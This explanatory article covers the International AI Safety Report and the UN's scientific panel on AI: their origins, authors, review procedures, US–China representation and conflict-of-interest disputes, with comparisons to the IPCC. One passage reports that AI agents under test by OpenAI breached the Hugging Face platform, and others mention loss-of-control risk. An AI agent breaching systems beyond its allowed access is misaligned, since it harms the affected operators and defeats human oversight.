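# International scientific assessment of advanced AI risks and cooperation between rival states

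## What international scientific assessments of AI are

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a review of existing research that experts from many countries write for governments. It covers what researchers know about AI's abilities and dangers, and where they disagree. Two multinational groups now publish such reviews. One produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its first report in July 2026. Scientists from the United States and China have taken part in both, while their governments compete for the lead in AI.

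### General-purpose and frontier AI

Both groups write mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It includes the models behind chatbots, as well as software agents, which plan and carry out multi-step work with little human supervision. Task-specific AI does one job, such as reading eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for the disease.

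The line between the two kinds is partly a matter of judgement. The latest edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts models that predict the structures of many types of biological molecule as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other tasks, such as designing new molecules.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes task-specific systems that could cause comparable harm. A model at the frontier when one assessment comes out may be well behind it by the next, which is one reason both groups publish repeatedly.

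### How an assessment differs from research, testing and regulation

International scientific assessments draw on existing research rather than new experiments. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly told the UN Panel to work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the Safety Report describes its task similarly. The UN Panel's report, for example, uses country shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For that study, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements and other public records to build a dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems, and estimated their performance, cost and power needs. Nobody had published a comprehensive dataset of this kind before. Panel members can judge which studies deserve trust and which questions remain open, but their figures are only as reliable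 as the studies they come from.

An assessment covers the whole field, while a safety test, which specialists call an evaluation, examines a particular model or system. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in software, or question it about dangerous pathogens and grade the answers. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and the UN Panel warns that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Assessments draw on published test results but do not certify any model as safe.

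Neither assessment obliges anyone to act, including governments. The General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. Regulation, by contrast, places duties on companies and people. For example, European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

That separation is easier to maintain in a report's text than in the public statements that accompany it. When the UN Panel released its findings, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders in a press release to use them to act together "without delay" (United Nations, 2026). As a political officer, Guterres was free to make this appeal, but a sceptical government may not distinguish it from the scientists' text.

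### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers must choose between acting on AI risks before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. This choice is called the evidence dilemma. It arises because AI systems change within months, while researchers need longer to collect and check evidence of how the systems affect people and institutions.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help. A novice would still have to obtain materials, and it is hard to tell how much such practical barriers still hold people back. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

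A government with the same test results could make the safeguards compulsory, but it might then write into law a measure that does little to stop attackers and hinders legitimate biologists. If it waits for better evidence, the most convincing evidence might be an attack. More research would help, but newer models would be out by the time the results came in. In July 2026, the UN Panel still listed the malicious use of biological and chemical technologies among the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions.

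Bengio and colleagues give both sides of the dilemma: early action can entrench ineffective rules, and delay can leave societies exposed. The UN Panel mentions only the danger of delay in its executive summary, which, read on its own, favours early action. The Panel also describes more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release, all of which could shorten the wait for evidence.

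### The two assessments

The governments at Bletchley Park initiated the first of these assessments, the Safety Report. The British government provides much of its secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on the drafts. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), drew on 75 experts and offered "a snapshot of the current scientific understanding". The February 2026 edition drew on more than 100. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Emerging risks include misuse by criminals, systems that escape human control,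 and wider effects on work and personal autonomy.

The UN Panel has a broader remit and a more formal status. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and gave it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one summary report a year on the opportunities and risks of AI, and may add shorter thematic briefs. Their Preliminary Report of July 2026 covers health, education, agriculture, human rights and child safety, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, a limit that matters a good deal for relations between rival states. The Panel therefore does not assess autonomous weapons or the military aspects of the misuse of biological and chemical technologies.

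The two groups have separate origins, but they overlap. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Chronology, November 2023 to December 2026

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, China and the United States among them. The main events since then are these:

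| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | Interim Safety Report; AI Seoul Summit; US–China talks on AI, Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi agreement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, creating the UN Panel |
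| February 2026 | Second Safety Report; appointment of the UN Panel's members; India AI Impact Summit |
| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel's Preliminary Report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington; US–China agreement on an AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Planned date of the next US–China round |

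### Why the United States and China dominate the subject

Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run general-purpose AI. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and few organisations can afford that. Most of those that can are in the United States or China. By the UN Panel's figures, the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. Companies in the two countries also develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

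The computing shares are rough estimates. They come from a study by Pilz and colleagues, who stopped collecting data in early 2025 and estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Their 500 or so systems are those they could find that passed a minimum size, so "top 500" does not mean a complete ranking. They also recorded where the machines are, not who uses them, and a company can rent computing power in another country through a cloud service. They still consider the overall distribution broadly representative, and they describe Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. The exact percentages may well be wrong by now, but only a very large error would bring a third country close to the leading two.

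China had about a fifth of the American computing power in one dataset but about three-fifths as many notable AI models in another. The UN Panel, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The comparison is loose because the count does not measure how capable each model is, but it suggests that computing power alone understates China's position.

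Neither country is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, whose main factories are in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. Each company has at least 80% of the world market for its step. Third countries therefore have some influence over the supply of hardware, though much less over the design and release of frontier models.

Because of this concentration, a safety measure adopted by only one of the two leading countries doesn't cover a large part of frontier development. The concentration also means that most other governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, as the UN Panel found. An international assessment gives them an account that comes from neither a developer nor one of the two rivals.

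### Forms of cooperation and channels for talks

Scholars use the terms "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" differently. The definitions here follow *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did not set up any joint work to do so. Collaboration means doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration.

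By these definitions, the Bletchley Declaration was mostly coordination between governments, while scientists who draft an assessment together are collaborating. Collaboration can require more disclosure, since laboratories that test a model together may have to show each other their methods, while governments can endorse the same statement about risk without revealing anything.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1 also includes the dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 and the incident channel that Xinhua (2026), in *Urgent*, reported alongside it. The channel is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

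Track 2 dialogues are talks between private experts. In one example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from China and Western countries meet and issue joint statements. The scientists can speak more freely than officials, but their statements don't bind any government.

Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with private experts. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has that mix, since the UN General Assembly opened it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It is an imperfect example because it is a large public event with a ministerial segment, and people more often use the term for small, closed meetings.

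## Who commissions and writes the reports

Governments started both assessments but left the writing to experts. At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to develop an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Britain, as host, then commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The UN Panel took longer to set up because all 193 member states had a say in its terms. The Safety Report depends heavily on its Chair, whereas the General Assembly gave the UN Panel's two co-chairs no comparable authority over the text.

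### The Safety Report's Chair and secretariat

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim edition and the first full edition. Under these rules, the Chair had the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers, and the content, down to the wording. The Chair also appointed the Senior Advisers, established researchers who guide the writers and comment on drafts. Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who could object to a passage but could not block it.

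The British government intended to review these rules before any further edition. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give the writing team joint "full discretion" over the content and the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements could conflict if the Chair and the writers disagreed, in which case the Chair would presumably still decide.

When it announced the rules, the UK government said they were inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. But a plenary of all member governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, as the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke explained in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the Safety Report's rules between them.

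The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 staff for the 2026 edition, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, supplied the other five. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat handles the recruitment of writers and advises the Chair on whom to appoint. It also collects the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and helps make the text suitable for policymakers. Britain took on this work only until the participating countries could agree on a long-term international home for it. In February 2026, an International AI Safety Report press release still placed the secretariat in the British institute.

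The UK government maintains that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. In the foreword, Bengio (2025) wrote that Britain had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. Both the government and Bengio have an interest in being believed, but the rules support their claims, since no British official has a veto. Civil servants who help choose the writers and coordinate the edits may still have some less visible influence.

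### The Safety Report's writers, advisers and reviewers

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the work, with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Their institutions are in these countries:

| Country of institution | Writers |
|---|---|
| United States | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
| Canada | 2 |
| France | 2 |
| Germany | 2 |
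| China | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 |
| Independent, no institution | 2 |
| Not placed (Telic Research) | 1 |

Two-thirds of the writers work at American or British institutions. Only one institution in the table is in Asia, and none is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The count is based on workplace, not nationality, and a few placements are debatable because some small research groups have staff in several countries.

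The Asian institution is Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Its writer, Kwan Yee Ng, also wrote for the 2025 edition, when the group included Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Two of the 24 Senior Advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

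The Chinese government also nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. In July 2025 its nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*. On the same list, the United States had a lawyer from the Commerce Department, Japan had the chief technology officer of Sony, and the other countries had a mixture of professors and civil servants. Panel members comment on drafts and undertake to promote the findings in their own countries.

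The American seat seems to have lapsed soon afterwards. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still counted 30 countries on the advisory panel. The February 2026 edition names 29. Its list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, but it contains every country from the July list except the United States.

Companies take part as reviewers. Eighteen commented on the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, LG and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None was a Chinese AI developer, although one, Zhipu.ai, had reviewed the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the absence, so Zhipu.ai may have declined or may not have been asked.

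The lack of reviewers from Chinese companies matters more than the small number of Chinese writers. Scholars at Tsinghua can judge arguments about evaluation methods, but they do not know what a Chinese company tests before it releases a model. Reviewers from Anthropic or Google DeepMind can correct a mistaken account of their own safeguards. For Chinese developers, the writers had to rely on public information or informal contacts.

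### How the General Assembly set up the UN Panel

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that Guterres convened in 2023, proposed a UN panel. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states committed to creating one. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote as resolution 79/325.

Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, pressed for "full inclusion of developing countries", while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the resolution vague. By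 Oweke's account, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they settled for a text that did not even set out how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

The negotiators changed the rules on membership during drafting. A United Nations (2025) draft from June would have allowed at most two members of the same nationality, and it included a request that the Secretary-General give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments. The United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members per affiliation and dropped the reference to government nominations. The final resolution includes both limits and restores the reference to government nominations.

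The limit on nationality prevents a country with many strong universities and companies from filling a large part of the Panel, and the limit on affiliation prevents a multinational company from supplying several members of different nationalities. The only employees the resolution bars outright are those of the UN system, so company employees can serve.

The Secretary-General proposes all 40 members of the Panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The members then elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027. Governments therefore keep some control over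 the Panel, because they can change its mandate or end it.

### The 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN's International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. In a recorded vote in February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had chosen. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Ressa.

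The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. Only the United States, China and Germany reach the limit of two. The United States and China, which dominate frontier AI, have a tenth of the seats between them. The members from the two countries, and from Russia and Iran, are these:

| Nationality | Member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Vipin Kumar | Professor, University of Minnesota |
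| United States | Martha Palmer | Linguist and computer scientist, University of Colorado Boulder |
| China | Haitao Song | Dean, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
| China | Jian Wang | Director, Zhejiang Lab; founder of Alibaba Cloud |
| Russia | Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank; chair of Russia's AI ethics commission |
| Iran | Hoda Heidari | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University |

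*Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) gives Song's position, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives the others. Both Americans are university researchers. The Chinese members are closer to industry and policy. Wang built the cloud business of one of China's largest technology companies, and Song's biography mentions "high-level policy-making". All four serve in a personal capacity, and none now works at a leading developer of frontier models.

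Nationality is a poor guide to where a member works. At least seven members of the UN Panel have their main post at an American university or company, although only two are American, so American institutions are much better represented than the limit of two suggests. Heidari, one of the seven, teaches in Pittsburgh. Neznamov works in Moscow for a state-controlled Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Only Song and Wang appear to be based in China.

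### Instructions, interests and donors

Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity, with the legal status of UN experts on mission. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The General Assembly did not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

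Such a promise gives members grounds to refuse if a ministry or an employer tells them what to write. It does less to counter the ordinary wish to stay on good terms with whoever pays them. A professor at a public university has this problem too, but it is worse for an executive at a state-controlled bank or a researcher at a company whose products the Panel assesses.

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide the Panel with staff support "within existing resources", and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions on condition that these are public. The listed supporters of the Preliminary Report, which do not include the United States or China, are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. They gave money or support in kind.

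The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to entrust the task to that office alone. The staff come from across the UN system. Nine rapporteurs belong to other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and they report to the Panel rather than the university on matters of content. The Panel's FAQ states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

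The UN Panel has more formal protections than the Safety Report. Its members have a legal status and a written promise, and their funding does not come from one host country. The Safety Report relies on the British government's assurance and on its Chair, Bengio, who has final authority.

### People who serve on both bodies

Five of the UN Panel's 40 members have had a recent role in the Safety Report, and Bengio is the most visible of them. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are Senior Advisers to the 2026 edition. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025, and Heidari helped to write the 2025 edition.

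The staff overlap too. Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community contributed to the UN Panel's Preliminary Report.

The overlap helped the UN Panel, which had about three months between its first meeting and publication, because members who had worked on the Safety Report already knew much of the literature. It also means a mistaken emphasis in one assessment can pass into the other. However, 35 members have no link to the Safety Report on the published rosters, enough to outvote the rest or withhold their own support.

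### What each body may cover

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to emerging risks after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel. They dropped chapters from the 2025 edition, including those on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on risks to human autonomy.

Governments of poorer countries lost by this, because two of their main concerns, unequal access to AI research and dependence on a few foreign suppliers, are now handled largely by the UN Panel. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data are essential for India and the Global South. The edition's chapters on risk do not cover that access as a separate topic.

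The UN Panel has the broader remit, but it excludes military AI. Although the General Assembly put this exclusion in the resolution's preamble rather than its numbered paragraphs, the Panel treats it as binding. The Panel can therefore examine whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme.

The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw in practice. A model that can find software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army, and it would need the same safeguards against theft in either case. The Panel can study the model's abilities and safeguards as long as it leaves out the military use. But it cannot say how much of the total danger comes from states, which may be a large share for some risks.

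The Safety Report is not bound by the UN's exclusion of military AI, and it covers the use of AI in cyber operations by state-associated groups. But neither full edition has a chapter on military AI, so the two assessments largely leave out the uses of AI that most worry American and Chinese defence planners. The exclusion probably made consensus at the UN easier, since governments could support the Panel without opening their weapons programmes to its scrutiny.

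### Disputes over the composition

**Geography.** The Safety Report's writers come overwhelmingly from rich Western countries. The Expert Advisory Panel only partly makes up for this, because its members, who come from 29 countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Brazil, give technical feedback on the text but do not write it. One could defend this arrangement on the grounds that frontier AI research is concentrated in a few places and that the Chair should choose writers for what they know. That defence is reasonable for a chapter on model evaluations but weaker for one on jobs, since conditions in Lagos or Jakarta differ from those in London and the people who study them often live there.

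The UN Panel does much better by nationality, with eight members from African countries, but four of them hold professorships in Europe or North America. Those four may know their home countries well, and several work on African problems, but the Panel still broadened the range of authors' backgrounds more than the range of institutions that employ them.

Bengio, who chairs the reports, said in a United Nations statement as co-chair of the Panel that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". A sceptic could object that a Chair who holds this view and has final authority over scope and writers can shift a report's emphasis towards extreme risks without changing a single finding. The objection has some substance because the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, although Bengio and colleagues had other reasons for this change.

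The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair, Bengio. His appointments are better evidence of this than the disclaimer, because they include people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser, are among the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. They can contest how a chapter weighs the evidence on loss of control, but the Chair decides whether to include such a chapter. At the UN, the other members elected Bengio to a position he shares with Ressa, whose concern is the integrity of public information.

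**Ties to states.** The United States objected to the UN Panel. Its representative warned of international bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied to the complaint about selection by citing the number of candidates and the review by three UN bodies. Euronews (2026) quoted him as promising that the Panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to all member states, whatever their technological capacity.

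The American complaint about transparency has some force. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but the Panel's FAQ does not explain how the reviewers ranked 2,600 people or why these 40 ranked highest. The roster gives less support to the charge of authoritarian influence. Four of the 40 members are nationals of China, Russia or Iran, and one of those four works in Pennsylvania. The four could not get a finding adopted by themselves, but they might be able to soften one if the other members valued unanimity enough, and nothing in the resolution rules that out.

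**Ties to companies.** Employees of AI developers review the Safety Report, but none of its 2026 writers lists an AI developer as an employer. The 2025 edition notes that the computer scientist Pascale Fung served as a Senior Adviser before she joined Meta. The UN Panel, by contrast, has company employees among its members: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, as well as Neznamov of Sberbank. They know how companies build and use AI, which academics often don't, but they are also helping to assess their employers' industry.

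The Preliminary Report's passage on open models names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat, each from a company where a Panel member works or used to work. Any survey of open models would include Llama and Qwen, so naming them is no sign of favouritism. But a reader who wondered about GigaChat would want to know whether Neznamov was involved in the passage and how the Panel handles such cases.

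Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* makes the same complaint about money. It argues that the Panel names its donors but gives no amounts and does not explain how it manages their influence or the interests of its members. The public list of donors satisfies the General Assembly's demand for publicity but does not answer the criticism, since a government that pays for one meeting would appear on it the same way as a foundation that pays for half the secretariat.

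The most serious allegation came in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Four days earlier, the Panel had criticized OpenAI in a brief on the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), concluded that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".

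That harshness suggests the Panel was not protecting OpenAI, but it does not rule out donor influence, because a donor's interests may differ from those of a company it once financed. Some people who fund AI companies also fund research on AI risk, and they might welcome an alarming report. To judge whether such ties shaped the text, outsiders would need the members' declarations of interest, the size of each donation, and a record of who withdrew from which discussion.

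## How a draft becomes an agreed text

Bengio can settle a dispute over the Safety Report's wording himself, while the UN Panel's 40 members need a text that most of them will accept. Neither he nor the Panel needs a government's consent to publish, but the IPCC does, because governments must approve the summary of each of its reports line by line.

### The Safety Report's rounds of review

Two advisers helped Bengio plan the second edition between February and July 2025, and it came out in February 2026. The writers first showed early drafts to outside specialists. Much of this early review presumably came from the roughly 70 informal reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues thank, including the labour economist David Autor.

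The writers then produced a consolidated draft for the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil-society organisations to review. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair adopted the comments they thought appropriate. They list the reviewers but not what each one asked for, so a reader cannot tell whether Meta, for example, got a passage changed.

The UK government's published rules for the first report are more specific about governments' nominees. The Expert Advisory Panel was to meet at least twice, with Bengio presiding, and he and the secretariat had to seek consensus among its members before he used his final say. The members then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government (2025) states that the January 2025 edition followed these rules. In July 2025, with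 the second edition under way, the government still described the right to have a dissent printed, so that right probably applied to the second edition too.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition of May 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest, but acknowledged in a closing note that they also research how to assess and reduce risks. He then asked them for evidence, and 14 companies reviewed the next edition. This gave interested parties a chance to argue about how serious the risks are.

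The writers also choose which studies to trust. Bengio allowed sources that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. The signs of quality he listed are that a source describes its methods and their limits, engages with earlier research, and discusses objections in good faith. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts this reliance on judgement with public health, where experts score studies under a formal system called GRADE. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, has helped write every edition of the Safety Report. Judgement suits a field in which companies announce important results on their own websites, but two competent teams could select different studies and reach different conclusions.

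The last steps can be quick when one person is in charge. The 2025 edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024 and appeared eight weeks later. During those weeks, Bengio added a signed note about new test results from OpenAI, which he could hardly have done if 30 governments had needed to approve the wording.

### A dissent from Ireland

The interim edition ends with a page headed "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. In the first, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". The text said that the future of AI was still open, but Seoighe feared that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and so reduce the text's effect on policymakers.

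In the second entry, Seoighe asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects public information, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. Seoighe also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before companies build and release a system, and called the lack of such an explanation "a significant omission". No other member, including the American and Chinese nominees, recorded an objection.

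The first complaint may have had some effect. In the key findings of the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other experts warn that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" but say that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. But the interim edition had already made a similar point, and Bengio does not mention Seoighe in connection with it. The request about human rights had less lasting success, since the 2026 edition leaves the subject mainly to others, including the UN Panel.

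Neither full edition has an annex of differing views. Perhaps the writers resolved every objection, or nobody wanted to dissent in public. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but it doesn't say who disagrees with whom.

Instead, the writers describe researchers' disagreements in the text itself. On loss of control within the next several years, the 2025 edition reports that some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. A minister can learn more about the field from this than from one nominee's footnote, but not how many experts hold each view, so a view with a handful of supporters can look as common as one that most researchers share.

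### The UN Panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its Preliminary Report in the three months after its first meeting in March 2026. Its members met in person once, for a three-day plenary, and held more than 60 virtual meetings, or four to five a week. The Panel presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts" and describes no outside review before publication. If there was none, the members were the only scientific check on each other's work, apart from comments by the UN staff who helped them.

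The Panel's members agreed on the text by "broad consensus", which does not commit each member to every point. According to a disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The Panel did not publish a vote, name dissenters or use a standard scale of confidence. It listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on economy-wide productivity.

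The executive summary warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". The Panel that published it includes members from China and Russia, but the disclaimer leaves open whether they accept that warning. This ambiguity probably protects them at home and may have made it possible to include the warning. But it also lets a government dismiss any finding it dislikes by suggesting that the experts it trusts never agreed to it.

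### How the IPCC agrees its reports

The IPCC, which the UN set up in 1988, takes much longer and involves governments at several stages. According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts, and an overseeing Bureau selects the authors for their knowledge and to balance regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The authors meet repeatedly over several years and debate to reach agreement, without voting.

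Outside experts review the first full draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who responded to about 78,000 comments.

The authors also use calibrated language, in which ordinary words have fixed meanings. "Confidence" ranges from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Terms for "likelihood" correspond to probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. An author who gives an outcome a 70% chance therefore cannot call it very likely, however worrying it is.

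An AI assessment could adopt the confidence scale fairly easily, but the likelihood scale would be much harder to adopt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that forecasters can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Nobody can do the same for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. A figure such as "10% by 2030" would look as precise as a climate projection without having passed a comparable test. The 2026 Safety Report took the more modest step of including scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

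At the end of the IPCC process, government delegates and leading authors meet, usually for about a week, to agree on the Summary for Policymakers. They go through it line by line, and the delegates must reach consensus. The authors can refuse any change that would contradict the science. Governments accept the underlying chapters as a whole and do not edit them. The main benefit of the procedure is that once governments have approved a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations.

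Although the authors can keep false statements out of the summary, delegates can still have some true ones removed. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries by income and compared their emissions, because the groupings might have affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. In a summary on AI, delegates might remove a chart of computing power by country, or a sentence about which states' hackers use AI.

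### The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries are phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty requires them to review their controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Governments tell the Scientific Assessment Panel which questions to answer. Scientists write the report, other scientists review it, and authors and reviewers meet to settle the executive summary. Government delegates do not approve the text. Separate panels cover environmental effects and technology and costs, so the atmospheric scientists do not have to judge whether industry can afford a substitute.

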